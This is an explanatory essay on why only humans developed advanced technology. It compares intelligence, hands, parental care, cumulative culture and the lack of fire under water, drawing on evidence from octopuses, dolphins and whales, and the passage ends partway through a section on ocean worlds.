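# Is intelligence enough for advanced technology? The evidence on hands, parental care and inherited knowledge

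## The question and how comparing species can answer it

Apes, monkeys, elephants, dolphins, crows, parrots and octopuses can all solve problems they have never met before, and several of them use tools. Only humans have gone on to develop farms, metalworking, engines and cities. Biologists and anthropologists want to know why, and so do astronomers, because the answer affects how many civilisations they should expect to find elsewhere. Frank Drake, the astronomer whose equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, thought it reasonable to believe that technology would develop on most planets with life, though he granted that some experts on evolution disagreed. Moynihan recounts in *Thanks for all the fish* that Drake cited the bottlenose dolphin as evidence that an intelligent animal need not be technological.

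The simplest explanation for why only humans developed advanced technology is that we are the most intelligent animals and other species weren't intelligent enough. Other explanations point to hands, a long childhood, the way people live in groups, knowledge inherited from earlier generations, or the luck of living on land. Comparing these explanations requires defining a few terms.

*Intelligence* is an individual's ability to learn, reason and solve new problems. It doesn't include knowledge taught by others or physical abilities, because those belong to the competing explanations. *Dexterity*, the ability to grip, turn and shape objects precisely with hands, arms, a beak or a mouth, therefore counts separately.

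Stout (2013), in *Neuroscience of Technology*, called technology an ill-defined term and said it usually means human action that uses or modifies objects, has a complex structure with several levels, and passes between people socially. *Advanced technology* is a narrower term for tools and processes that build on one another until they include things like farming, metals and engines.

Many animals learn skills by watching or copying others (*social learning*), and a behaviour that spreads and persists in a group this way is a *tradition*. In *cumulative culture*, knowledge improves over generations until, by the definition in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), no single person could have invented the result alone. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse designs before a better one replaced them (Richerson and Boyd, 2020,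 *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*). How much a group can accumulate depends partly on how accurately skills pass from one individual to the next (*transmission fidelity*).

It also matters what "needs" means when someone claims that technology needs intelligence. Wheat needs water and nitrogen. Each is necessary, since wheat fails without it, but not sufficient, since watering barren sand grows nothing. If a farmer's soil is rich but dry, water is the *binding constraint*, because everything else is in place and irrigation alone brings up a crop. If a neighbour's soil is both dry and exhausted, irrigation does almost nothing. Someone who watched it fail might wrongly conclude that water is unimportant, because water becomes the binding constraint only once the other conditions hold.

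It is easy to make the visitor's mistake with animals. A clever species without technology proves that its degree of intelligence is not enough to produce technology, but intelligence may still be important, and the example alone can't tell us which of the many things the species lacks would have made the difference.

### Armstrong's argument from octopuses and dolphins

Stuart Armstrong's *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* (2014), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, briefly argues that intelligence is not the rare step. Armstrong first points out that human intelligence does not show that intelligence evolves easily. Only an intelligent species can ask the question, so the askers would find themselves intelligent however rare intelligence was. This bias is called *observer selection*. Evidence from chimpanzees and gorillas does not avoid it, because they are close relatives of humans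 and intelligent species tend to have intelligent relatives. The evidence has to come from lineages only distantly related to humans.

Dolphins are distant enough relatives of humans. Our last common ancestor with them was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs, and Armstrong infers that evolution can get from that animal to a dolphin's level of intelligence fairly easily. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably less than a centimetre long, with the simplest possible brain, and the same reasoning suggests that evolution can get from there to an octopus's intelligence fairly easily too. If the small mammal was less intelligent than a modern octopus, which Armstrong thinks is a modest assumption, these two steps overlap and together cover the whole range from almost no brain to a dolphin's intelligence.

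Later work on birds supports the premise that intelligence evolved separately several times. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a set of studies in *Science* as the best evidence yet that birds and mammals evolved intelligence independently. Their last common ancestor was a lizard-like creature that lived 320 million years ago.

Armstrong wanted to locate the Great Filter, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) noted that we see no sign of any civilisation having spread between the stars, and reasoned that at least one step on the path from dead matter to spacefaring life must be very improbable. Humanity has already been lucky if that step is in the past, but its outlook is poor if the step lies ahead. Armstrong concluded that the filter probably does not lie between the simplest nervous systems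 and dolphin-level intelligence, and guessed that it lies before the central nervous system.

This argument is persuasive about how intelligence evolved up to the level of dolphins, but it doesn't cover what came after. Armstrong lists the step from dolphin to human intelligence, and the step from human intelligence to technological civilisation, as two further places where the filter could be. Someone who believes that intelligence was the scarce ingredient can accept the whole argument and reply that human-level intelligence is what is scarce.

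Armstrong also acknowledges a problem with the argument, which is that it treats intelligence as a single scale. Octopuses may be good at puzzles but poor at dealing with one another. Armstrong suggests repeating the argument with distantly related animals that are highly social, such as certain insects. That would show that problem-solving and social skill each evolve easily, but not how easily both evolve in the same animal, and technology may well require both.

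Readers commenting on the post objected that dolphins have no limb capable of fine manipulation, so they could not build complex tools however clever they became, and that octopuses die after mating, so they cannot pass culture on to their young. One reader suggested that an octopus that never mated could raise a sibling's offspring, with which it would share about a quarter of its genes. Another replied that this would give it much less motivation than a parent has.

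Both objections start from the premise that clever animals are common, so neither supports the idea that intelligence was scarce. In these explanations, the scarce thing was dexterity for the dolphin, and parental care and teaching for the octopus. Both explanations are plausible but untested. An octopus has no living parents, but it also has a short life and lives underwater, so its failure to build anything doesn't show which of these matters.

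One participant tried to separate the causes with a thought experiment, suggesting that a community of human engineers in dolphin bodies, with a basic technical background, would probably reach a technological civilisation in the end. Another reader replied that without fire they would have no metals and would be limited to sharpened rocks and whale bones. The first then proposed a simpler case, dolphins with hands, to separate the difficulty of living in water from that of having nothing to grip with. Nobody can run this experiment, but its design is right, because a test for a binding constraint has to supply one missing ingredient and hold the rest fixed.

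### Individual cleverness, shared knowledge and the other answers

Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, divide the main explanations of human culture into two families. "Individual cognition" accounts, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's, hold that evolution made humans more intelligent, and that more intelligent individuals invent more and master harder ideas. "Cultural evolution" accounts, such as that of the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, hold that humans evolved special abilities to learn accurately from each other, and that knowledge then accumulated.

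Either way, culture is so useful that we would expect more species to have it. Boyd and Richerson reply that the mental machinery for accurate copying takes a lot of resources and is worth having only once there are many complicated things to copy. They conclude that it must have started as a side effect of something else, perhaps of predicting what rivals would do. Pinker replies that brains need a lot of resources too, and that the ancestors of humans happened to have a collection of traits that made large brains worthwhile. Stout and Hecht object that both replies rely on something that also needs explaining. Predicting rivals would be useful to many animals, so Boyd and Richerson would have to explain why the ability is rare, and Pinker would have to explain why human ancestors had the right traits.

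Their own proposal gives the hand a larger role. Stone toolmaking requires precise blows, and small errors can ruin the piece. In one training study, people who practised for an average of 167 hours over 22 months came to understand the task much better, but their physical skill barely improved. This suggests that good ideas and a good teacher are not enough, and that the limiting factor is long practice by a body that can do the work. The evidence comes from modern adults learning one craft, so it applies better to stone tools than to farming.

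Other researchers put the scarcity in other places:

- For individual cognition, Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, stress technical reasoning, the capacity that lets people keep acquiring and improving technical information.
- For culture, Richerson and Boyd argue that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population for many generations, produces things that no single genius could invent.
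- For social organisation, Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that the mental abilities behind culture evolved as adaptations to hunter-gatherer life, in which people move between camps and co-operate with many non-relatives.
- For long care, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy and others point to shared child-rearing. It increases *parental provisioning*, meaning all the energy that parents or helpers give the young, and so pays for a brain that grows slowly and a childhood spent learning.
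- For the environment, Bardi (2025), in *The Role of Carbon Dioxide in the Evolution of Intelligence*, proposes that low carbon dioxide over the past 50 million years or so made large brains easier to sustain.
- For a conjunction, Hanson suggests that the last improbable step may have required large brains and good hands to appear in the same animal at once.

Bardi's proposal could explain why clever animals appeared when they did. It does less to explain the gap between people and other clever animals, since crows and dolphins breathe the same air as people.

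### What one success and many failures can show

Stout and Hecht warn that the comparative methods of evolutionary biology are ill suited to unique events. Because only humans have advanced technology, every uniquely human trait correlates perfectly with it, whether or not the trait helped cause it. Among primates, for example, only humans have a true chin, but nobody thinks chins led to technology. To show that hands or long parental care are necessary, a biologist would want several technological species that all had them, but there is only one. Species without advanced technology are more informative, because each shows that the traits it has are not sufficient.

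Other clever species may lack advanced technology only because they have not had time to develop it. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, argues that clever animals are a recent development. The main evidence is *relative brain size*, the size of a brain compared with the usual brain for a body of that size, so that 1 is typical. An early relative of elephants, about 35 million years ago, scored around 0.2, about a tenth of the score of living elephants. The largest-brained dinosaurs had about the same relative brain size as ostriches and chickens. Mussini counts at least eight separate origins of social, clever, tool-using animals, all within roughly the past 100 million years: octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Mussini thinks that in principle living whales and dolphins, crows, parrots, apes and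 monkeys could all produce a civilisation within some ten million years. Dolphins are an awkward case for this explanation, because the group that includes them had its great burst of brain growth 15 to 20 million years ago, before there were any *hominins*, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees.

Mussini also argues that the last step, from clever animal to civilisation, is unlikely to be the improbable one, because hominins took less than ten million years over it. Observer selection complicates this argument. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Success within the hour is very rare, but when it happens, the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks each take 0.24 hours on average, and the one-hour lock takes 0.20. Someone who saw only the successes could not use these times to tell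 a hard lock from a nearly impossible one, and humans see only a success when they look at their own past.

A very short time is still some evidence that a step was easy, because easy steps take their usual short times. Hanson estimates that a typical hard step in the history of life takes about 300 million years, with durations spread roughly exponentially. A hard step would then finish within 10 million years about 3 per cent of the time. But the time should be counted from when the first suitable lineage appeared, well before hominins did. If that was as much as 100 million years ago, the chance of a hard step finishing in the time available rises to about 28 per cent, and Mussini's inference is much weaker.

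Human traits also changed together. Stout and Hecht note that stone toolmaking became more common after about 2 million years ago, when brains and bodies were also growing, and that further changes in tools and brains seem to coincide about 1.7 million and 0.7 million years ago. Changes in the brain could have led to changes in toolmaking, or the reverse. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes a study in which connections between parts of modern people's brains changed as they learned to make stone tools. Comparing living species cannot show which trait changed first, though dated fossils sometimes can.

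Brain size is a rough measure of intelligence. *Implications of Brain Evolution* (Falk, 2022) suggests that dolphins' high relative brain size may be partly an artefact of how brains scale with bodies, and that absolute size might be a better guide for whales and primates. Absolute size is a poor guide for birds. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Relative brain size does not apply to octopuses, whose nervous systems follow a different plan from those of vertebrates, so the evidence has to come from their behaviour.

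## Octopuses: skilled arms and no parents to learn from

An octopus can grip, pull and prise things open with its eight arms, so unlike a dolphin, it has limbs that can hold a tool. But it has no living parents and no company, and most species live no more than a year or two. Octopuses are cephalopods, the group of molluscs that also includes squid and cuttlefish. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived over 500 million years ago.

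### What octopuses can do

Modern research on octopus learning began in Naples in 1947, when the zoologist John Zachary Young and his colleague Boycott set out to find which parts of the brain an octopus needs for learning. Tens of trials were enough to train octopuses to attack one shape and leave another alone. *Cephalopod Behavior* (Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues, 2022) reviews the decades of work that followed. Octopuses play, differ in boldness, and can tell a neighbour from a stranger. In one experiment, octopuses that had seen each other through a transparent barrier touched each other less when they met than strangers did.

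Some octopuses also use tools. Pliny the Elder described one that waited for a large shellfish to open and then propped it open with a stone. Centuries later, the zoologist Jeannette Power supported the story with a first-hand account. More recently, biologists have documented what looks like planned tool use in one population.

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and about two thirds of them lie outside the central brain, so the arms can move with some independence from it. That independence may make it harder to make things, which requires matching what the eye sees to what the limb feels. Young never found firm evidence that octopuses combine sight and touch when they learn. A later preliminary experiment found that they do so to a limited extent, and Ponte and colleagues consider the question open.

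Octopuses are not exceptional at everything. In a reversal-learning test, an animal learns which of two places is correct, then has to relearn when the experimenter switches them. In *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* (2021), octopuses coped with up to 13 switches, and the best performance was seven errors before mastering a switch. Cuttlefish in another study got down to one or two errors, and American cockroaches learned a smell-based version in a single trial. The methods differed too much to rank the species, but these results give no reason to put octopuses at the top.

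### Whether octopuses learn by watching

In 1992 the biologists Fiorito and Scotto reported that octopuses can learn from each other. Untrained octopuses watched trained ones attack a red ball, and then tended to attack it themselves. The National Wildlife Federation's *Armed But Not Dangerous* describes the criticisms that followed. Octopuses with no training at all chose red balls more than three times as often as the alternative. Another critic, Gerald Biederman of the University of Toronto, pointed out that octopuses are reluctant to attack unfamiliar things, so the watchers may simply have got used to the red ball. Many scientists also doubted that a solitary animal would have evolved an ability useful only in groups.

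That last doubt is weaker than the first two, because an animal good at learning what predicts food could use another octopus's behaviour as one more clue, without any special ability to copy. Boal (1996) reviewed octopus learning a few years later and found the controversy unsurprising, since the result had wide implications for how social behaviour evolves. Ponte and colleagues now list social learning among the abilities that experiments have established, and cite several later studies, though Fiorito co-wrote their review.

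At most, the octopuses that watched others in the 1992 experiment copied which ball to attack. Passing on a technique would require them to copy how something is done, which is much harder.

### One brood and then death

Octopuses typically live alone and meet only to mate. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* (Holtze, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2021) gives the common octopus a lifespan of one year. A female breeds once. She fixes her eggs to a hard surface, guards them, strokes them with her suckers and blows water over them, and she is dead by the time they hatch. The young therefore get no food from their parents after hatching and have to find what their growing brains need themselves.

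Wang and Ragsdale (2018), in *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated*, followed 16 brooding California two-spot octopuses through this process. The mothers kept eating for about 8 days, but they grabbed passing crabs from the den instead of going out to hunt. They then fasted for about 11 days, although live prey was always available. After that they left their eggs, slammed into the corners of the tank, and groomed themselves so much that a few ate the tips of their own arms. Hunger doesn't explain this, because common octopus females can stay alert without food for over 38 days.

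The cause lies in the optic glands, which sit between the brain and the lobes that process vision and work much like the pituitary gland in vertebrates. The brain suppresses these glands until the octopus matures, when they swell and make the reproductive organs develop. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed them from brooding Caribbean two-spot octopuses that had already stopped eating. The females abandoned their eggs, started feeding again and gained weight, and some mated again. They lived 5.75 months longer than females that kept their glands. Exhaustion alone therefore does not explain death after breeding. According to *Cephalopods as Predators* (2017), nobody had studied the effect in any other cephalopod species.

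Wodinsky concluded that the glands were a "self-destruct system", and biologists looked for a single hormone behind it. Wang and Ragsdale found that several chemical systems were involved. After mating, genes for chemicals that control feeding became less active in the glands, and genes for making steroids became more active. When fasting began, a gene that can make tissues waste away in fruit flies also became more active. The University of Chicago's *What causes the octopus death spiral?* (2022) reports a follow-up study that found three steroid pathways. One of them produces a precursor of cholesterol that is toxic to people at high levels.

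Wang and Ragsdale suggest two reasons why evolution might have produced such a system. Octopuses eat each other, and hatchlings from one clutch often eat their own siblings, so a mother's death may keep her from eating her young. Adults also keep growing, sometimes doubling their weight in a month, and a population full of large old adults would leave hatchlings little chance of surviving. The first reason fits natural selection more easily, because sparing her own young helps a mother pass on her genes, while making room for all hatchlings helps her rivals just as much. If the first reason is right, a mother that survived might be more likely to eat her young than to teach them.

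### A model of brains and learning

Many theories hold that large brains evolved to cope with life in groups, and these theories have trouble with octopuses. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a more general theory on three assumptions:

1. Larger brains cost more. They need more calories, take longer to develop and make birth harder.
2. Larger brains can store more useful knowledge, such as where to find food or how to avoid predators.
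3. Animals with more useful knowledge survive better or have more offspring.

An animal can gain knowledge by working things out alone or by learning from others, but time spent on one can't be spent on the other.

Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated evolution under these assumptions, starting with 50 groups of ten animals that all learn alone. Each newborn inherits its parent's brain size and tendency to copy, with occasional mutations. It learns either from its parent or alone. It may then learn a second time, either alone or from other adults in its group, and the animals can evolve the ability to pick out the adults who know most. Some animals move to other groups, some die, and the survivors breed. Groups with more knowledge can support more members. The simulation runs for 200,000 generations.

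In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, an animal's chance of dying before it breeds is (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b), where b is the size of its brain, a is how much it knows, and λ is how much knowledge helps it survive. An animal with a brain of size 50 that knows nothing has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If it knows as much as its brain can hold, the chance falls to about 9 per cent when λ is 1 and about 3 per cent when λ is 2. They interpret a high λ as a rich environment, where an animal can get a lot of food with a little knowledge.

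Copying is better than learning alone only if the teacher knows enough to make up for what is lost in copying. An animal that learns alone fills, on average, a fixed share of its brain with knowledge. An animal that copies gets, on average, a fixed share of what its teacher knows, called the transmission fidelity. Suppose the first share is 0.5, the second is 0.9, and the animal has a brain of size 40. Learning alone gives it 20 units of knowledge, while copying a neighbour who also knows 20 gives it only 18. Copying is better only if a neighbour knows more than about 22.

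Most of the simulated species ended up learning mainly alone. In those that learned mainly from each other, brain size, group size and knowledge tended to rise together. Under a narrow range of conditions this became a runaway process, in which knowledge supported larger groups, larger groups contained more knowledge worth copying, and that favoured better copying and larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an average member had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of learning alone what the average member knew.

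Four conditions mainly decide which of these outcomes a species reaches:

- **Transmission fidelity.** When all the animals started as social learners, cumulative culture evolved in a wide range of cases once fidelity passed 85 per cent. When they started by learning alone, which is more realistic, it needed to be close to 100 per cent.
- **The payoff of learning alone.** If animals learn very well alone, copying rarely catches on. If they learn badly, there is little worth copying.
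- **The food and safety that knowledge brings.** If knowledge does little for survival, large brains cost too much.
- **Access to varied teachers.** Copiers need to meet adults who know different amounts, and to be able to choose the best of them.

Cumulative culture also depended on how offspring were distributed, and was most likely when a few knowledgeable animals did not have most of the young. These thresholds come from the simulation, and nobody has measured them in animals. Muthukrishna and colleagues also deliberately made copying hard, which they say may exaggerate the need for near-perfect fidelity.

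### A test on 79 species

The simulation also produced some large-brained species that learned alone. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, call this route to a large brain the Asocial Brain Hypothesis, and tested whether cephalopods fit it. Muthukrishna is a co-author. An earlier test of the theory had found that data on whales and dolphins were consistent with its social version. Before testing cephalopods, the team publicly registered its predictions that brains would be larger in richer habitats and that sociality would have a weak, absent or negative relationship with brain size.

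Adult brain measurements exist for only 79 of about 820 living species. The team read 3,933 papers on those 79 species, but had complete data on only three traits: whether a species lives on the seafloor or in open water, how deep it lives, and whether it is solitary or lives in groups. The analysis accounted for body size and how closely the species are related. It used shallow water and the seafloor as proxies for richer habitats, because they generally hold more food and species than the deep sea or open water. The table gives the main estimates in standard deviations of brain size (on a logarithmic scale), each with the range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value.

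| Comparison | Estimated effect on brain size | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Deep-sea rather than shallow-water species | −0.70 | −1.21 to −0.20 |
| Group-living rather than solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

For comparison, brain size increased by about 0.75 for each standard deviation increase in body length. The habitat effect is therefore large, though its range is wide. The range for group living includes zero, so the data don't show that it makes any difference. The estimate for group living was about the same (−0.24) among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish alone, so solitary, large-brained octopuses were not the only reason for it.

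Basava and colleagues warn against reading these results as causal. Rich habitats may favour larger brains, but larger brains may also let animals move into richer habitats, or some third trait may be linked to both. The prediction about sociality was also easy to meet, since only a clearly positive relationship would have contradicted it, and other ecological theories predict the same habitat effect. The results do count against the idea that large brains generally require a rich social life.

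### Whether living parents would make the difference

Octopuses evolved large brains without companions or parental care, so such care can't be necessary for their degree of intelligence. It might still be necessary for going further, as some commenters on Armstrong's post argued.

Wodinsky's operation added months to the mother's life but also made her abandon her eggs, so it doesn't show what octopuses with attentive mothers would do. Even an attentive mother could teach her young only if they stayed nearby, and in some species they drift away. *First Observation of Embryonic Development and Paralarvae of Amphioctopus kagoshimensis* (2025) explains that some octopus species lay a few large eggs that hatch into juveniles living on the seafloor, while others lay smaller eggs that hatch into drifting plankton.

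Some octopuses survive breeding. The lesser Pacific striped octopus can mate repeatedly and brood several clutches, as the journalist Stephanie Pappas reported for Live Science. Caldwell, Ross and colleagues (2015), in *Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus*, kept 24 adults of a related species and saw mating pairs share a den. Dying after one brood and living alone are therefore not fixed features of octopuses, and evolution could presumably change them in other species if that were advantageous. Neither species has developed technology, but both lack so much else that this is weak evidence about the value of parents.

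The model gives another reason to doubt that parents are the main thing octopuses lack. In the simulation, runaway culture depends on young animals learning from the most knowledgeable adults in their group, whether or not those adults are their parents. An orphaned octopus could in principle learn from its neighbours, but it meets few of them and they may eat it. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism in 21 of their 79 species and little information about the rest. Solitary habits and cannibalism would block this kind of learning even if every mother survived.

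A short life also limits what an octopus can learn and how long it can use that knowledge, but a longer life doesn't seem to be enough either. *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal* describes a female that guarded one clutch for 53 months. Brooding usually takes about a quarter of an octopus's life, so if this species follows that pattern, it lives for nearly 18 years. Deep-sea species had smaller brains for their size in the 2026 comparison, so the octopuses with the most time to learn may live where learning is least useful.

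Octopuses may also have no use for more intelligence than they already have for hunting and hiding. In the model, an animal that learns alone fills the same share of its brain with knowledge, on average, whatever the brain's size. Knowledge therefore cuts its risk of death by the same proportion at every size, while the burden of the brain rises with the square of its size. Evolution favours a larger brain only if it leads to enough extra offspring to make up for that burden, and beyond some size it doesn't.

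If one missing trait matters most, it is more likely to be tolerance of other octopuses than parental care, because tolerance would give the young many possible teachers, while a surviving mother would be only one. Tolerance alone would probably still achieve little. Octopuses would also need to live long enough to use what they learned and have a reason to copy accurately, and they still could not make fire under water.

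## Dolphins and whales: large brains and long care, without hands or fire

Cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) have much of what octopuses lack. They live long lives, mothers look after their calves, and the young grow up among adults they can learn from. They also have large brains. But no cetacean has a limb that can grip, and none can light a fire. Large brains, long parental care and company are evidently not enough for an animal that lives in the sea and has no hands to develop technology. It is much harder to say whether living in the sea or lacking hands matters more.

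### Brains, care and company

A sperm whale's brain weighs about 10 kilograms, more than any other animal's, according to *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) ranks toothed whales and dolphins second only to humans in brain size relative to body size. Cetaceans split from their land-living relatives about 50 million years ago, and their brains changed significantly only some 20 million years after they had become fully aquatic. Why their brains grew so large is an open question, according to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

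Whale and dolphin mothers put a lot of effort into raising their young, and in some species other adults babysit or nurse the calves. Fletcher (2026) reports in *Orca family secrets* that male killer whales stay with their mothers and follow their lead for life.

Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz (2017), in *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains*, tested whether large brains go with a rich social life. They sorted 90 species into three classes by average group size and compared brain size in the 46 with enough data. Species in mid-sized groups had the largest brains, followed by species that gather in "mega-pods" of dozens to hundreds, and then by species that usually travel alone or in small, shifting gatherings. At the same body size, species in mid-sized groups had brains an estimated 35 per cent or so larger than those in the smallest groups, though the confidence interval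 runs from 5 per cent smaller to 90 per cent larger.

They also scored each species' social behaviour, giving up to three points in each of eight categories, including alliances, care for others, group hunting, play, social learning and complex calls. Well-studied species have more behaviours on record, so the team corrected for the number of publications on each species. Larger-brained species scored higher, but they also ate more kinds of prey, so brain size was linked to diet as well as social behaviour.

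Unlike the cephalopod data, these results fit the social version of the cultural brain model that Muthukrishna helped to build. But the team defined the three classes by group size alone, so the claim that mid-sized groups have stable bonds rests on other knowledge of those species. The difference between classes also disappeared when the team used the encephalisation quotient, a common measure of relative brain size that they consider unreliable. And a large brain may make a complicated social life possible rather than result from one. The evolutionary biologist Robert Barton, who was not involved in the study, warned in Scientific American against inferring causes from these correlations.

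### Traditions and tools

Cetaceans also have traditions. In the early 1980s, observers in the Gulf of Maine saw one humpback whale add a tail slap to the usual method of trapping fish with bubbles. Over the next three decades, the slap spread to hundreds of other humpbacks that summered there, according to the Sierra Club's *Whales Like Us*. One whale improved a technique and others adopted it, all without hands, though a single improvement falls well short of cumulative culture.

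Some cetaceans also use objects. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear a basket sponge on the beak while they search the seafloor for food. Dolphins elsewhere find buried fish by echolocation, so it was unclear why these ones poked around in the rubble. To find out, Patterson and Mann (2011), in *The Ecological Conditions That Favor Tool Use and Innovation*, foraged with sponges themselves. The fish they disturbed live under rubble and have no swim bladder, which makes them hard to detect by echolocation. Dolphins have to dig for these fish, and the sponge protects their beaks.

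In 2025 Michael Weiss, of the Center for Whale Research, and colleagues reported that killer whales in the Salish Sea, off the Pacific coast of North America, make a tool. A whale bites off the end of a kelp stalk, then rolls it between its own body and a partner's. The team saw this on 8 of 12 days, in males and females of all ages and in all three pods, according to the University of Exeter, which collaborated on the study. Whales mostly paired with close relatives on the mother's side or with others of similar age. The sessions last up to 12 minutes, and whales with flakier skin may do it more, according to Scientific American's *Orcas’ Killer Skin-Care Routine Relies on Kelp—And Help*. Nobody has yet shown that the rolling improves their skin.

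The university called this the first evidence of toolmaking by marine mammals. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a tool, because *Solitary humpback whales manufacture bubble-nets as tools to increase prey intake* argues that the rings of bubbles humpbacks blow around their prey are also manufactured tools.

More such behaviour probably remains undiscovered. Researchers had studied these killer whales for nearly 50 years when they filmed the kelp rubbing, on the first day they flew a drone with a better zoom. The list of known cetacean tools is short partly because it is hard to see under water.

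The known tools suggest that a mouth can choose an object, bite it to length, carry it and put it in place. It cannot easily hold one object still while working on it with another, as a person does when striking a stone or tying a blade to a handle. The killer whales get round this by using a second whale's body as the other surface, which works for rubbing but would work poorly for drilling a hole. The sponge and kelp tools each have only one part, and no one has seen a cetacean use a tool to make another tool.

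### Missing hands or life in water

Dolphins may lack technology because they lack hands, but living in water could also be the reason. The two explanations make different predictions about the dolphins with hands that one of Armstrong's readers imagined. If the lack of hands is what holds dolphins back, those dolphins would in time build much the same things as people have. If water is what holds them back, they would make nets, knives and perhaps pens for fish, but get no further.

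No living animal shows whether a lack of hands limits dolphins' technology. Sea otters handle rocks well with their paws and octopuses have arms, but neither has gone beyond simple tools. However, neither has a dolphin's brain and society, and Shark Bay's dolphins, which have both, have no limbs that can grip.

Living in water may explain why cetaceans lack hands as well as fire. Janet Mann, who has studied the sponge-carrying dolphins for decades, told Scientific American that tool use seems rarer in the sea partly because streamlined animals have limbs that grasp poorly. But cetaceans' closest living relatives on land are the even-toed hoofed mammals, such as cattle, pigs and hippos, and none of them can grip with its feet, so the ancestors of whales may never have had grasping hands, even on land.

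We can learn no more here by comparing species, but we can still approach the question by studying fire, because whether something burns depends on chemistry, which we can test without a second technological species.

### What fire needs

In *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), the biologist Edward O. Wilson argued that humans are the only technological species because such a species must first acquire an unlikely series of traits: life on land, a large body, grasping hands, and then a diet with meat and the control of fire. A large body matters because a small one cannot carry a human-sized brain, and land matters because technology beyond simple stone tools needs fire. By this argument, no descendant of a dolphin or an octopus could develop advanced technology unless its ancestors had first moved ashore.

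Balbi and Frank (2023), in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, put numbers on the fire requirement. Burning needs a fuel and a substance to react with it, and in the open air that substance is oxygen. They compared the oxygen that animals need with the oxygen that a fire needs:

| Oxygen in the air | What it allows |
|---|---|
| About 2 per cent | Animals around 1 millimetre long, with simple circulation |
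| About 12 per cent | Animals the size of the smallest mammals, around 3 centimetres |
| About 16 per cent | The lowest level at which paper burns |
| 18.5 per cent | Below this, paper rarely catches light |
| Above 20 per cent | Paper reliably catches light |
| 21 per cent | The present level |

Balbi and Frank settled on 18 per cent oxygen as the practical minimum for open fires. The ignition tests used paper, so the figure for wood or charcoal may differ a little, but not by enough to close the gap between 12 and 18 per cent. A planet with oxygen in that range could have active and perhaps intelligent animals, but no campfires. Earth's oxygen may have been in that range for a few tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago. If so, a toolmaking species alive then could not have cast metal, however intelligent it was.

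The lack of fire matters most for metals. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at about 1,535°C, and until the industrial era people reached such temperatures by burning wood and charcoal. Making bricks, synthetic fertiliser and refined oil also takes heat. The simplest forms of farming do not, so the lack of fire rules out metals and engines under water more convincingly than it rules out every part of advanced technology.

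The sea is an even greater obstacle to fire than thin air, because an open fire cannot burn under water, whatever the atmosphere above contains. Balbi and Frank accept that intelligent, tool-using life could evolve in the sea, but they expect its technology to stall for lack of a concentrated source of energy.

### Whether an aquatic species could do without fire

The anthropologist Cadell Last challenged Wilson in Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition*. Last agreed that a technological species probably needs a large body and some kind of grasping limb, which might be a tentacle. But we know of only one such species, so we cannot tell whether its route was the only one. Visitors to Earth three million years ago would have seen nothing special in our small-brained ancestors, and we might be making the same mistake about dolphins.

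This is a fair warning about sample size, but it does not explain how a species could work metal in the sea. The most concrete suggestion is volcanic heat. Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, note that water from some seafloor vents exceeds 400°C and that lava from undersea volcanoes starts out well above 1,000°C. Vent water is far too cool to melt copper. Fresh lava may be hot enough, but the toolmaker would have to work beside an eruption, and seawater cools lava quickly. Balbi and Frank object more broadly that such substitutes, including focused sunlight, lack the advantages of burning plant matter, which is possible almost anywhere on land, keeps itself going, can be carried and is easy to learn. A species that relied on hot vents could work in only a few places, if it could survive there.

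Another possibility is a material that contains its own oxygen and can burn with little or none from the air. A marine species would have to find or make such a material without the help of fire. Lingam and colleagues say that no one has identified a concrete underwater equivalent of fire.

Dolphins have an option that octopuses do not, because they breathe air. An air-breathing animal that had hands and could haul itself out as seals do might tend a fire on a beach or a rock while living mostly at sea. For such an animal, having hands could matter more than living in water. But it would be returning to life on land, which Wilson thought necessary.

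The case against underwater metalworking is strong, though it rests on the lack of known alternatives. Metalworking probably requires both hands and fire, so giving a dolphin hands would remove only one of the obstacles.

### Why we find ourselves on land

Astronomers think that worlds with oceans and no dry land greatly outnumber worlds with continents. If technology arises as easily in oceans as on land, most technological species should be marine. Lingam and colleagues examined how surprising it would then be for us to live on land.

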